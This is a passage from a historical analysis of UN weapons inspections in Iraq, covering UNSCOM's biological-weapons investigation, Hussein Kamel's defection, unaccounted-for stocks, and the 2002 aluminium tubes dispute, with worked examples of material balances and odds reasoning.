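Evidence beyond growth medium also supported the case. In 1992 Ekéus had asked many governments about sales to Iraq but learned little about biology, because most assumed that exports of fermenters and growth medium were legitimate. This time he wrote to the ambassadors of five European countries and named companies in each, which made the request harder to ignore. Barton and Spertzel visited several of the firms between April and June 1995. Oxoid and Fluka, which had sold Iraq growth medium, opened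 their files. Niro, a Danish company, described an order for four dryers that it had turned down after its government discouraged the sale. A German company refused to cooperate, even when the inspectors showed it a telex recording Iraq's order.

The inspectors also worked out how TSMID numbered its orders. If they had a document for the 96th purchase of 1989, they knew there had been at least 95 others that year, even if they had seen none of them. But a supplier's records could also be wrong. Iraq had ordered storage tanks from the company Olsa, which found it cheaper to send its standard fermenters and label them as storage tanks, so an inspector relying on the paperwork alone would have missed the fermenters.

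The April 1995 report listed several contradictions in Iraq's account. When UNSCOM produced evidence, Iraq admitted that TSMID had bought four filling machines, which can put liquids into ordinary containers or munitions. Iraq said the machines were for a pesticide project at Salman Pak and that bombing had destroyed them. But it had previously declared no pesticide work at Salman Pak, and had said it moved all the equipment out before the bombing began. Iraq also denied trying to order anthrax strains known to be suited to weapons, although the potential supplier confirmed the attempt.

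At Al Hakam, Iraq had fitted the animal house with costly filters on both the incoming and outgoing air. The filters would make sense for experiments with infectious germs, but not for a building where staff only fed animals. A potential supplier said that Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratories. Iraq denied it, and when inspectors asked for the ventilation plan, it said that page was missing. Iraq claimed to have been building one of the world's largest single-cell protein plants, but it could not show any public announcement of the project and had never let a foreign contractor or supplier visit. It had also given a false destination for a fermenter it bought for the plant.

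Iraq's pesticide claim was no more convincing. Tucker explains that the dryer on the production line could make particles too fine to settle on crops but the right size for people to inhale. In 1997, Iraqi scientists at Tuwaitha tested the product and found that it did not kill pests. Tucker also writes that inspectors noticed a gap in the staff lists, which named top officials and technical staff but hardly anyone in between. Iraq said only ten scientists had worked on its biological research. UNSCOM suspected Iraq was hiding its senior scientists, and eventually identified more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

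Some of the evidence was more ambiguous. In January 1995, inspectors watched a recording of a worker in protective clothing at Al Hakam. Several took it as a sign of secret production, because they thought the Iraqis did not know the cameras were on. But Iraq's records gave the date the cameras had started working, and Iraqi staff sometimes did provocative things on camera to see how UNSCOM would react.

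Almost every item on the list had an innocent explanation, but Iraq needed a different one each time, and several of them contradicted each other. In April 1995, UNSCOM presented its evidence to a panel of scientists from several countries, who supported its conclusions.

### The admissions of July and August 1995

In March 1995 Iraq submitted a new "full, final and complete" declaration, which still described a small defensive research programme with ten staff. UNSCOM considered the declaration so far from the evidence that it did not begin to verify it. At the end of May, Iraq refused even to meet the biological experts who had come to Baghdad with Ekéus.

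Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, then offered a bargain. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* of 11 October 1995, he wanted UNSCOM to state that the chemical and missile files were closed and that monitoring was working, and the IAEA to close the nuclear file. If the prospects for lifting sanctions then looked good, Iraq would address the biological issue in late June. Ekéus reported to the Security Council in June that Iraq had met most of its chemical and missile obligations but still had not disclosed the biological programme. Aziz found the report positive enough to satisfy him.

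On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had produced two agents in large quantities at Al Hakam. It denied putting them into weapons. UNSCOM's experts replied that several matters were still open, including weaponisation, the date the programme began and the material balance.

The inspectors' evidence had made Iraq's denials useless, since UNSCOM would not report Iraq disarmed while 17 tonnes of growth medium were missing. Smithson argues that this evidence left Iraq no choice but to admit the biological programme. But hopes of sanctions relief also influenced when Iraq admitted it, and perhaps whether it did so at all. Without the embargo, Iraq could have kept denying the programme even though the inspectors did not believe the denials.

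Later in July, Iraq drafted its next declaration and left out anything that would have revealed weaponisation or a link to the military. UNSCOM also strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production figures to account for the missing growth medium. UNSCOM had published the missing amount in its April report, so Iraq knew how much it needed to explain, and a new Iraqi account that matched the figure was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

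Iraq formally submitted the declaration on 4 August, still denying weaponisation. It had threatened to end all cooperation if the Security Council made no progress towards lifting sanctions by 31 August.

On 7 August Hussein Kamel, the former head of the weapons programmes and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad for Jordan. Within a week, the Iraqi government invited Ekéus back and withdrew its ultimatum. It claimed that Kamel had ordered technical staff to hide information from the inspectors and kept this from Aziz and other senior officials.

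When Ekéus arrived on 17 August, Iraq told him to disregard the declaration it had submitted thirteen days earlier. It admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the Gulf War, and that the programme had involved more agents and sites than it had declared. It said it had destroyed these weapons in 1991, but UNSCOM could not confirm how many had been destroyed or where.

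On 20 August, as he prepared to leave, Ekéus complained in public that Iraq had not handed over a single document to support its new account. An Iraqi general then asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that the general said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and some banned missile components. There were well over half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear programme. Iraq had always said it had destroyed all such records in 1991. It now said that in the summer of that year officials had ordered the weapons sites to pack up their important documents and give them to the security services.

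### Did the defector expose the programme?

Iraq admitted producing biological agents more than a month before Kamel left. Many people still credited him later with revealing the biological programme, including, Smithson writes, a US president and a British prime minister. Smithson calls the claim "patently untrue", and the dates in UNSCOM's reports support this. UNSCOM told the Security Council in April 1995 what it suspected and why, and by July Iraq had confirmed that the programme was offensive and that Al Hakam had produced agents for it.

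Iraq admitted production before Kamel left and weaponisation ten days after he left. The myth may have lasted partly because the two admissions came within seven weeks of each other and are easily confused. Even The Trench, in summarising an inspector's work, wrongly dates the admission of weaponisation to July.

Smithson also rejects the belief that the farm documents gave the biological inspectors an "avalanche" of useful material. UNSCOM's October report supports her on this too, noting that the biological papers seemed to be only a fraction of what the programme must have generated and that they did not cover some of the studies Iraq had described orally. The documents were far more valuable on chemical weapons. They forced Iraq to admit that its work on the nerve agent VX had been much larger and more advanced than it had declared.

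She is less convincing when she dismisses the idea that inspectors found only what intelligence agencies already knew. The inspectors established a great deal that the agencies could not, but the notes to her own book show how much the agencies contributed, including the Israeli tip about growth medium and the CIA's lists of people to interview. The inspectors had seen the containers at Al Hakam in 1991 without grasping their importance. A fair account would credit the inspectors with proving the case well before Kamel left, with help from foreign intelligence and the suppliers.

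Kamel's departure still made a large difference. UNSCOM had suspected weaponisation but had not made Iraq admit it, and the ultimatum might have ended the inspections within weeks. Iraq dropped the ultimatum and disclosed the filled bombs and warheads, apparently because it feared what Kamel would tell the inspectors. He had not yet told them anything. Ekéus first met him on 22 August, after the admissions in Baghdad and the visit to the farm.

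UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, the record of Ekéus's meeting with Kamel, shows that Kamel himself supplied little of the information about the biological programme. Ekéus told him that UNSCOM knew Iraq had put agents into bombs in December 1990, and Kamel agreed. Asked about missile warheads, Kamel said there had been very few. Ekéus suggested 25, and Kamel said yes. That answer adds little independent evidence, because Ekéus had supplied the number.

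### What Kamel said in Amman

The meeting in Amman lasted about three hours. Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA asked about the nuclear programme, and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM took notes while an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court translated. The document is a summary of a translation, so its exact wording should not carry too much weight.

In the most important passage of the interview, Kamel said that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical weapons, and added, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." Earlier, when Smidovich asked about the biological weapons and agents, Kamel had answered that nothing remained. He also said that nuclear work had stopped.

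Kamel also said that Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for making missiles, and nuclear designs on microfiche. He said Saddam's special guards were hiding two missile launchers in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme. Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers when it had no missiles left, and Kamel replied that it was the first step towards returning to production. People could therefore quote different parts of the interview to argue either that Iraq was still dangerous or that it had disarmed.

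There were good reasons to take Kamel seriously. He had run the programmes and knew the people in them. He confirmed that Rashdiya had been the centre of the centrifuge work, which Iraq was still denying. When Zifferero showed him a supposed letter to Kamel about nuclear matters, he called it a fake, as the IAEA had already concluded. He also had little obvious reason to tell the inspectors that Iraq was disarmed. He said he would now work against Saddam's government, and a defector seeking foreign support would normally gain more by exaggerating the threat.

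There were also good reasons to doubt Kamel's account. He first said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the inspectors arrived. When Smidovich objected that UNSCOM had found no traces of this, Kamel said it had happened before they came. He also said that Iraq had ended its VX programme after the war with Iran, and that he could not recall chemical weapons production resuming before the Gulf War, except perhaps on a minimal scale. The United Nations report that October concluded that the VX work had continued until December 1990, continuously and on an industrial scale. Kamel also denied that Iraq had tried to build a bomb quickly from reactor fuel after invading Kuwait, although the Iraqi government had just admitted it.

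Some of this may have been poor memory, but he also had a reputation to protect. Iraq was blaming him for the concealment and claimed he had hidden the documents at his farm. He dismissed both accusations as a joke. By presenting himself as the man who had ordered the weapons destroyed, he could distance himself from a policy he had helped to run.

UNSCOM needed remains or records to settle the matter, whether or not it trusted him, but Iraq had trouble supplying them. In late August, Iraqi officials showed inspectors a place where they said they had destroyed the warheads, but they later changed their story and could not identify the site with any certainty. This left the quantities unresolved for the rest of the decade.

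Spertzel remained unconvinced. In written testimony to the U.S. Senate, he called Iraq's claim to have obliterated the programme in 1991 "patently not true". He had a point about the programme, since Iraq had kept Al Hakam, its equipment and 22 tonnes of growth medium, and UNSCOM did not demolish the plant until 1996. But Kamel had been talking about weapons, and he appears to have been largely right about those, because investigators found no remaining stocks after the invasion.

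### Kamel's name in the case for war

American leaders often mentioned Kamel when arguing for action against Iraq in 2002 and 2003. In a speech on 26 August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney described the defection and the chicken farm to show that defectors had often revealed more than inspections. Cheney also cited Kamel among the sources for the claim that Iraq had resumed trying to acquire nuclear weapons. But Kamel had left Iraq seven years earlier and had told the IAEA that the nuclear work had stopped.

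In October 2002, President George W. Bush said that the defection had forced Iraq to admit producing more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other agents. Iraq gave figures adding up to that total only after Kamel left, but anyone listening would have concluded that he had exposed the programme. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, accurately told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had admitted the scale of its VX production only after inspectors obtained documents as a result of the defection.

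None of the three mentioned that Kamel had said the weapons were destroyed. They could have argued that he was unreliable on this point, or that Iraq might have rearmed since 1995. Either argument would have had some force, but would have weakened him as a witness to what Iraq possessed in 2002. Instead, they cited his defection only as proof that Iraq hid weapons from inspectors.

*Newsweek* reported what Kamel had said about the weapons less than a month before the invasion. By then nobody could ask him to explain his contradictions, because gunmen had killed him within days of his return to Iraq in February 1996.

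## Weapons destroyed without records, and the end of the first inspections

When Hussein Kamel said in Amman that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, he was repeating a claim the Iraqi government had made, with changing details, since March 1992. Most of the claim later turned out to be true. UNSCOM could not confirm it because Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret, said it had destroyed the records too, and gave false figures to protect other secrets.

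### The summer of 1991

In April 1991 Iraq chose to declare only part of its arsenal. According to *Disarmament* (1999), the main part of UNSCOM's closing account, Iraq held back two-thirds of its operational long-range missiles. In June Iraqi guards blocked inspectors looking for the calutrons, and the heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA flew to Baghdad to demand that Iraq comply.

Iraq later said that Kamel ordered the destruction of the undeclared weapons in early July. According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), Iraq said it had kept the weapons for about two months because it thought its existence was at stake, then got rid of them because they would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM".

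Iraqi teams blew up missiles and warheads in the desert, melted engine parts in foundries, threw other parts into rivers and poured the nerve agent VX onto the ground. By Iraq's later count, they destroyed 85 imported missiles, 242 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons and nearly 30,000 bombs, rockets and other munitions, almost all of them empty.

Resolution 687 required international supervision of all such destruction, so Iraq broke it even if it really destroyed every item on this list. Supervision would also have produced a trustworthy record. In early July 1991, UNSCOM's inspectors watched Iraq destroy 48 declared missiles and could count them. Iraq destroyed the other 85 later that month and in October, with no outsiders present.

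The records Iraq eventually produced were poor. Its evidence that it had destroyed 157 bombs filled with biological agents came from a few pages of an army officer's diary. Its account of some imported missile launchers kept changing. Iraq first said it had lost them in the war with Iran, then that it had destroyed them in the summer of 1991. After UNSCOM disproved this, Iraq said it had destroyed five of them that October. When UNSCOM asked in 1997 why the army had wanted to keep such equipment, Tariq Aziz ordered the Iraqi experts in the room not to discuss it.

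UNSCOM therefore had to dig for remains, and it recovered those of between 43 and 45 of the 45 warheads designed to carry chemical or biological agents that Iraq said it had destroyed. Engine parts were much harder to account for. Iraq said it had disposed of about 108 tonnes of parts and tools, but the first digs turned up far fewer items than its lists showed. Iraq then said it had dug up most of the missing parts in 1992 and melted them. It presented 91 metal ingots, but only 24 showed any sign of engine parts, and the same foundries had been melting other scrap at the time. When the ingots didn't account for all the missing parts, Iraq said it had thrown the rest, about two tonnes, into rivers. Inspectors recovered 300 to 400 kilograms there.

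Any of these explanations could have been true. But Iraq offered each one only after the previous one had failed, which is also what it would have done if it had kept the parts.

### Why Iraq declared 89 missiles destroyed

UNSCOM had a specific reason to distrust Iraq's account. In 1992 Iraq declared that it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles. In October 1995 the United Nations reported that the true number was 83, and that Iraq had inflated the count to hide undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missile engines.

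Iraq had to account for every missile it had imported. It could not admit using some in secret tests without revealing what the tests were for, so it apparently counted them among the missiles it claimed to have blown up, which made the totals agree.

This lie did not conceal any surviving missiles, but an inspector who learned that Iraq had destroyed six fewer than it claimed, and did not know about the tests, could reasonably have concluded that Iraq was hiding those six.

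The count changed again in late 1995, when Iraq produced an inventory listing 85 imported missiles. Excavations in 1996 and 1997 turned up engines from 83 of them. The other two are the ones missing from UNSCOM's balance of 819. The inventory also listed seven missiles made in Iraq, which Iraq described as training models, but inspectors found no remains of them.

### The reversal of 1995

Until that autumn, UNSCOM thought it had nearly finished its work on missiles and chemical weapons. In UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), dated 20 June, Ekéus recorded telling Aziz that "most of the work was now done", apart from the biological programme. He told the Security Council that UNSCOM could be confident that Iraq had no significant banned missile or chemical capability left, and that the remaining uncertainties did not look like an attempt to hide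 weapons. He accepted that nobody would ever verify what had happened to every item, because of Iraq's wars and its own destruction of weapons and documents.

The investigation of VX seemed to be going well. Iraq had supplied original records of its ingredient purchases and had shown inspectors where it had buried one of the ingredients. Samples from the pits contained that ingredient, and the pits were roughly the right size.

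Within four months, the documents from Kamel's farm and Iraq's new admissions had overturned much of this. In March 1995 Iraq had declared that it worked on VX only from April 1987 to September 1988, in laboratory quantities, and gave up because the product was poor and unstable. In fact the work had begun by May 1985 and had gone on to industrial production. An Iraqi document from 1989 proposed storing a compound one step short of VX and converting it when needed. Iraq now admitted making 65 tonnes of choline, an ingredient it used only for VX. That was enough for about 90 tonnes of the agent, and Iraq's stocks of two other ingredients would have been enough for more than 400 tonnes.

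The missile declarations were also false. Iraq had built its own engines, flown three missiles with chemical warheads, and designed missiles with ranges of up to 3,000 kilometres. UNSCOM told the Council that it no longer had a firm basis for counting Iraq's missiles and could not rule out hidden stocks of VX.

The June report had badly misjudged Iraq's past programmes. It was closer to the truth about existing weapons, since investigators found no stocks after the invasion. The sampling at the burial pits helps explain the mistake about past programmes, because it confirmed one of Iraq's statements but could not reveal the years of VX work that Iraq had left out.

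Iraq was also still breaking the rules. In July 1995 a middleman shipped Iraq guidance instruments for banned missiles, and Jordan intercepted more that November. Iraq first denied any involvement, then admitted it. Iraq had also kept more than a dozen older instruments, including a set that an engineer had supposedly taken home as a "souvenir". UNSCOM asked why Iraq would want parts for missiles it said no longer existed.

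The reversal changed how UNSCOM interpreted gaps in the evidence. In June 1995 it had regarded missing records as an unavoidable result of war and secret destruction. By January 1999 it was convinced that Iraq was withholding the relevant documents. This conclusion was reasonable, because Iraq had claimed to have destroyed documents that were later found in a chicken house.

### What remained unaccounted for

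The main open items in UNSCOM's January 1999 report were:

| Item | Iraq's account | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Imported missiles | 819 acquired, all used or destroyed | 2 |
| Missiles made in Iraq | 7 training models, destroyed in 1991 | 7 |
| Missile warheads | 210 destroyed in secret | about 50 |
| Missile propellant | over 500 tonnes destroyed in secret | all of it |
| Artillery shells filled with mustard agent | 550 lost after the Gulf War | 550 |
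| Bombs filled with biological agents | 157 destroyed in secret | about 100 |
| VX | 3.9 tonnes made, the last 1.5 poured away | 1.5 tonnes |
| Anthrax | 8,445 litres made, none left | no firm figure; Iraq could have made at least three times as much |
| Growth media | used, lost or destroyed | at least 2,160 kg |

The missing quantities were small compared with the more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents already destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision. But some of the missing items would still have been dangerous if they existed. Iraq argued that the mustard agent in the 550 shells would have decayed long ago. Inspectors then tested a dozen similar shells from an old storage site and found that the agent was still 94 to 97 percent pure.

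The dispute over VX was partly about whether Iraq had ever put it into weapons, which Iraq denied. In 1998 American and French laboratories found chemicals left by the breakdown of nerve agent on fragments of missile warheads, while a Swiss laboratory found none, according to IPS's *DISARMAMENT-IRAQ* (1998). All three found chemicals that come from decontamination compounds, which conflicted with Iraq's claim that the warheads had held only alcohols. UNSCOM's experts had also calculated that Iraq had ingredients for 200 tonnes of VX, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Chemical Weapons*. These findings were good evidence that Iraq was lying about its work before 1991, but they did not show that any VX was left.

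The anthrax estimate had a similar limit. UNSCOM worked out how much Iraq's fermenters and growth media could have produced, and Iraq had no records for most years to show that it had made less. Once Iraq admitted it had used much of the missing growth media to make agents, the unexplained amount fell from about 17 tonnes to just over two. The remainder included at least 520 kilograms of yeast extract, enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax. UNSCOM called this figure uncertain, and thought the true one was probably much higher, because Iraq had opened many of the containers and some had the wrong labels. Iraq also claimed to have lost 705 kilograms of another ingredient, peptone, mostly to thieves. UNSCOM thought Iraq had chosen a number that would bring its balance to zero.

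UNMOVIC reviewed all this again before it issued its own list on 6 March 2003, two weeks before the invasion. It grouped about 100 unresolved issues into 29 clusters and suggested what Iraq could do to settle each cluster, so that nobody could change the requirements later. Re-examining old files had made the list longer in places. *Disarming Iraq* (Conetta, 2003), which summarises both lists, notes that UNMOVIC doubted Iraq's claim to have used up 14 imported missiles in tests, which UNSCOM had accepted. UNMOVIC also saw signs that Iraq had made perhaps 7,000 litres more anthrax than it declared.

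### How a balance can show a gap when nothing remains

Suppose a state bought ingredients for chemical weapons over ten years, used most of them, and handed over the rest for destruction, so it now has none left. The invented figures below, in tonnes, compare its records with what happened.

| | Records | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired | 20,000 | 19,400 |
| Used in production | 14,500 | 15,000 |
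| Leaked or spoiled | 0 | 400 |
| Destroyed in front of inspectors | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| **Left over** | **1,500** | **0** |

The suppliers delivered 600 tonnes less than the order books show. Production used 500 tonnes more than the plant recorded, because workers did not log failed batches. Another 400 tonnes leaked away, and nobody wrote it down. None of these errors exceeds 3.5 percent of the quantity it affects, but together they leave 1,500 tonnes unaccounted for:

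600 + 500 + 400 = 1,500

A balance of zero would not prove the state innocent either, because errors of the same size in the opposite direction could produce it while 1,500 tonnes sat in a warehouse.

Iraq said it had acquired about 20,150 tonnes of key ingredients and used 14,500, which should have left about 5,650. It declared only 3,915 tonnes on hand in January 1991, 1,735 tonnes less than that. Iraq blamed the gap on poor records of deliveries and consumption, and on spills and leaks.

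That explanation has some support, because Iraq's figures were sometimes wrong in the other direction. By Iraq's own figures, it should have had 477 tonnes of phosphorus oxychloride left, but UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 576. Inspectors also counted 7,305 empty rockets where Iraq had declared 6,880. Iraq had nothing to gain from these surpluses, so they suggest careless bookkeeping. Conetta adds that even the US Defense Department, in peacetime, lost track of 1.2 million protective suits. But Iraq had also deliberately falsified its missile figures, so UNSCOM could not assume that the other discrepancies were honest mistakes.

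War damage made Iraq's weapons harder to count. Iraq said that allied bombing in 1991 had destroyed 41,998 munitions. UNSCOM accepted about 34,000 of these losses based on physical remains and documents, but the storage sites were too badly damaged for anyone to count the pieces. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, predicts the same difficulty in Iran in a recent blog post, *Coercive Disarmament in Iran*. He expects the war there to end with intrusive inspections, and warns that credible accounting will be "extraordinarily difficult" where records, buildings and equipment have been destroyed, scattered or looted. Inspectors may also face leaking bunkers, unexploded bombs and armed groups that no government controls.

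Evidence from outside the balance could have helped. Conetta points out that more than 2,000 inspections since 1991 and constant American surveillance had found no large hidden stocks, and he argues that this should have raised confidence that there were none. This evidence was relevant but weaker than it sounds, since inspectors had also visited Al Hakam for years before they could prove what it was.

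### From "unaccounted for" to "has"

UNSCOM wrote in January 1999 that 1.5 tonnes of VX "remain unaccounted for". It had also found traces of a VX breakdown product where Iraq said it had poured the agent away, but could not tell how much had gone into the ground. Within days, *Newsweek* reported that, according to UNSCOM, Iraq "has" 1.5 tonnes of VX and at least 550 mustard shells (clipping in India Environment Portal, *Iraq has 1.5 tonnes nerve gas*, 1999).

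Government leaders later made the same change, treating an estimate of what Iraq could have produced before 1991 as a stockpile it still had in 2002. UNSCOM had said that Iraq could have made several times more biological agent than it admitted. In October 2002 President Bush said inspectors had concluded that Iraq had "likely" made two to four times the amount it admitted, and called this "a massive stockpile of biological weapons that has never been accounted for".

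In his State of the Union address in January 2003, Bush said the UN had concluded that Saddam Hussein had the means to produce over 25,000 litres of anthrax. He also said Hussein had given no evidence of destroying them. The number closely matches UNSCOM's calculation of how much anthrax Iraq could have made with the missing yeast extract. UNSCOM had not said that the yeast extract still existed, or that Iraq had made anthrax from it.

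On 18 March 2003, Tony Blair, the British prime minister, listed for Parliament what inspectors had left unaccounted for in 1998. He openly inferred that Iraq still had the weapons, calling it "palpably absurd" to claim that Saddam had since decided to destroy them. But Iraq claimed to have destroyed most of them in 1991. It was reasonable to doubt that Iraq had destroyed everything, but UNSCOM had dug up the remains of many weapons and accepted that Iraq had destroyed about 13,660 munitions in secret.

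### Spying, bombing and four years without inspectors

After 1995 UNSCOM increasingly searched for hidden documents and the people hiding them. This took inspectors to the offices of Iraq's security services, which also protected Saddam Hussein. In June 1996 Iraq agreed to let inspectors into all facilities, and UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. The Washington Institute recounts that Iraq then often declared sites "presidential areas" and closed them to foreigners. Iraq also stopped UNSCOM from sending missile motors abroad for analysis.

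In July 1998 inspectors at air force headquarters found a document that contradicted Iraq's count of the chemical bombs it had used in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector and refused to return it. Iraq later explained that the document's figures left out three airbases whose records it had lost in 1991. This may have been true, but seizing the document made the explanation harder to believe. On 5 August Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM's disarmament work.

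Iraq had complained for years that the United States was using the inspections to spy on it, and the United States had denied doing so. Early in 1999 *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* reported that the complaint was true. According to the *Post*, American intelligence had used the UN operation to eavesdrop on Iraq's military without UNSCOM's knowledge.

An Intercept article highly critical of American policy cites further allegations by Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector. Ritter says that CIA officers on early inspection teams recorded the exact positions of military factories, which American cruise missiles hit soon afterwards, and that the United States tried to use UNSCOM to support a coup in 1996. Those are one man's claims, but The Intercept reports that the US Air Force confirmed another charge, that American planners used UNSCOM's data to choose bombing targets in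 December 1998, many of them unconnected with banned weapons.

The spying gave Iraq a good reason to refuse access even where it had no weapons to hide, so a refusal was weaker evidence of a violation. The spying does not excuse Iraq's false declarations, most of which had nothing to do with protecting its leader. Iraq also had reason to doubt that openness would bring the promised relief from sanctions. Conetta notes that the elder President Bush and his secretary of state had said in 1991 that they did not expect to lift sanctions while Saddam was in power.

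The last major dispute showed that a refusal to admit inspectors could mislead. In December 1998 Iraq kept inspectors out of the ruling party's headquarters, and President Bill Clinton cited this among his reasons for bombing Iraq. According to The Intercept, the CIA later discovered that Saddam had been in the building and had kept the inspectors out to hide his location.

Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus in 1997, reported to the Security Council that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors left on 16 December, shortly before American and British forces began four days of strikes. IPS's *POLITICS-IRAQ* (1999) reports that Iraq then announced it would not let them back. The monitoring of Iraq's factories through cameras, unannounced visits and equipment checks also ended.

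UN weapons inspectors did not return to work in Iraq until 27 November 2002. UNMOVIC found that the years without inspectors posed a different problem from the earlier ones. For the years before 1998, it could compare the quantities Iraq declared with suppliers' records and with what inspectors had dug up. For the years after, Iraq declared that it had done nothing forbidden. UNMOVIC wanted evidence of this, but if Iraq had made no weapons, it would have no production records or wreckage to show.

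## The aluminium tubes and the Niger documents

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), which gave their joint view and noted where individual agencies disagreed. As late as December 2000 they had seen no major steps by Iraq to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme. In the estimate, most agencies judged that Iraq had started rebuilding it at about the time UNSCOM left in December 1998. They expected Iraq to have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it, though not before 2007 to 2009 unless it obtained the nuclear material abroad. They got those dates by taking an older calculation that Iraq needed five to seven years to produce the material and counting from 2002.

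US intelligence agencies had "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, according to the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, the presidential commission that later investigated the failure. They claimed high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Satellite images and intercepted messages had revealed little about nuclear work, and the agencies had very few informants. The main new evidence since 2000 was an order for aluminium tubes.

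### The order for 60,000 tubes

In *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (2003), Albright traces the purchase. In 2000 Iraq's military procurement organisation asked a Baghdad trader to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. The order went through firms in Jordan and Australia to a factory in China, which shipped about 2,000 tubes in May 2001. American and Australian intelligence had found out about the deal, and Jordan seized the shipment when it arrived.

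UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose without UN approval. A defence of the CIA in National Review stresses this and adds that an Iraqi agent claimed the tubes were for racing cars. The Jordanian firm told its supplier that a Canadian company would turn them into car parts. These lies showed that Iraq was evading sanctions, but it would have needed to lie about an illegal order whether the tubes were for rocket parts or nuclear equipment.

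### Why CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas inside a closed tube called a rotor, which has to be very strong. A CIA analyst known in the press as "Joe", who had worked in the American centrifuge programme, concluded that the tubes were meant to be rotors. The tubes' inner diameter was close to that of the Zippe centrifuge, a design from the 1950s. The CIA also compared their thick walls with those of the Beams centrifuge, an older American design that Iraq had worked on in the late 1980s.

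The precision of the order seemed to support this, because Iraq had specified that the tubes' dimensions could vary very little. The CIA thought nobody would pay for such accuracy in a rocket, which is destroyed when it is used. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists on conventional ground weapons, agreed that rockets were a "highly unlikely" use. CIA contractors also spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions a minute, which the agencies treated as a rough sign that it could serve as a rotor.

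Critics objected that Iraq had tested much better centrifuges before the 1991 war. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that aluminium rotors were the only ones it had made without extensive foreign help. Iraq had also revived an obsolete technology before, when it built its calutrons. After the surprise of 1991, it was reasonable to think that Iraq might choose a poor design, but this did not show that it had chosen this one.

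### Why other specialists thought they were for rockets

The US Department of Energy oversees the laboratories that had developed America's own centrifuges. Its specialists agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into rotors, but thought this unlikely. By May 2001 they had found a better explanation in Iraq's past use of similar tubes for an 81 mm rocket, a copy of the Italian Medusa aircraft rocket. Iraq had declared 160,000 such tubes after the 1991 war, and IAEA inspectors had seen thousands. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research accepted the Energy Department's judgement.

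Albright's measurements, in millimetres, show how closely the tubes matched the rocket. Some of the rotor diameters below are calculated from the other dimensions he gives.

| | Tubes Iraq ordered | Iraq's 81 mm rocket | A Zippe rotor | Iraq's carbon-fibre rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 | 868, cut from 900 | under 400 | 614 |
| Outer diameter | 81 | 81 | 76 | about 148 |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 | 74.4 | about 74 | about 146 |
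| Wall thickness | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | aluminium alloy | carbon fibre |

To use the tubes in the rocket, Iraq only had to trim them and machine their ends. To use them in a Zippe-type centrifuge, it would have had to cut each tube to less than half its length and remove more than two-thirds of the wall's thickness. Only the inner diameter closely matched that of a Zippe rotor, and other Zippe rotors had different diameters. Albright reports that Joe, when asked which Zippe design he had used for comparison, admitted that there were several and he had picked the one that fitted.

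A centrifuge made from the tubes would also have performed poorly. The carbon-fibre machine that Iraq built before the 1991 war could separate four to five times as much uranium. According to the WMD Commission, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the aluminium machines to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. Over several attempts, Iraq sought enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly seeking the bomb had ever operated so many. Each machine would also have needed bearings, end caps and an outer casing, and nobody had detected Iraq buying these in anything near the numbers required.

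### Telling the two explanations apart

The tubes were dual-use, so proving that they could work in a centrifuge settled very little. The useful question was how much more likely each piece of evidence would be under one explanation than under the other. In terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if for centrifuges ÷ chance of the evidence if for rockets)

Suppose an analyst starts out very suspicious and thinks centrifuges four times as likely as rockets. The strong alloy suits both uses, so the fraction for it is about 1 and the odds hardly move. The exact match with the rocket is different. If the tubes are for rockets, the match is almost certain. If they are for centrifuges, suppose there is one chance in fifty that they would match by coincidence. The odds become:

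4 × (1/50 ÷ 1) = 0.08

The probability that the tubes are for centrifuges is therefore about 7 percent. The figures are invented to illustrate how a good test can outweigh strong suspicion.

The calculation fails if Iraq chose the rocket's dimensions as a disguise, because the match would then be just as likely under both explanations. The CIA and the Army's specialists argued that the rocket story was a cover. But sanctions banned the tubes even for rockets, so the disguise would have gained Iraq little. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991, made much the same point after the war. The middlemen had also told their suppliers that the tubes were for cars, not rockets. The Washington Post (2003) quoted an official who had examined the tubes and said their inscription included the word "rocket".

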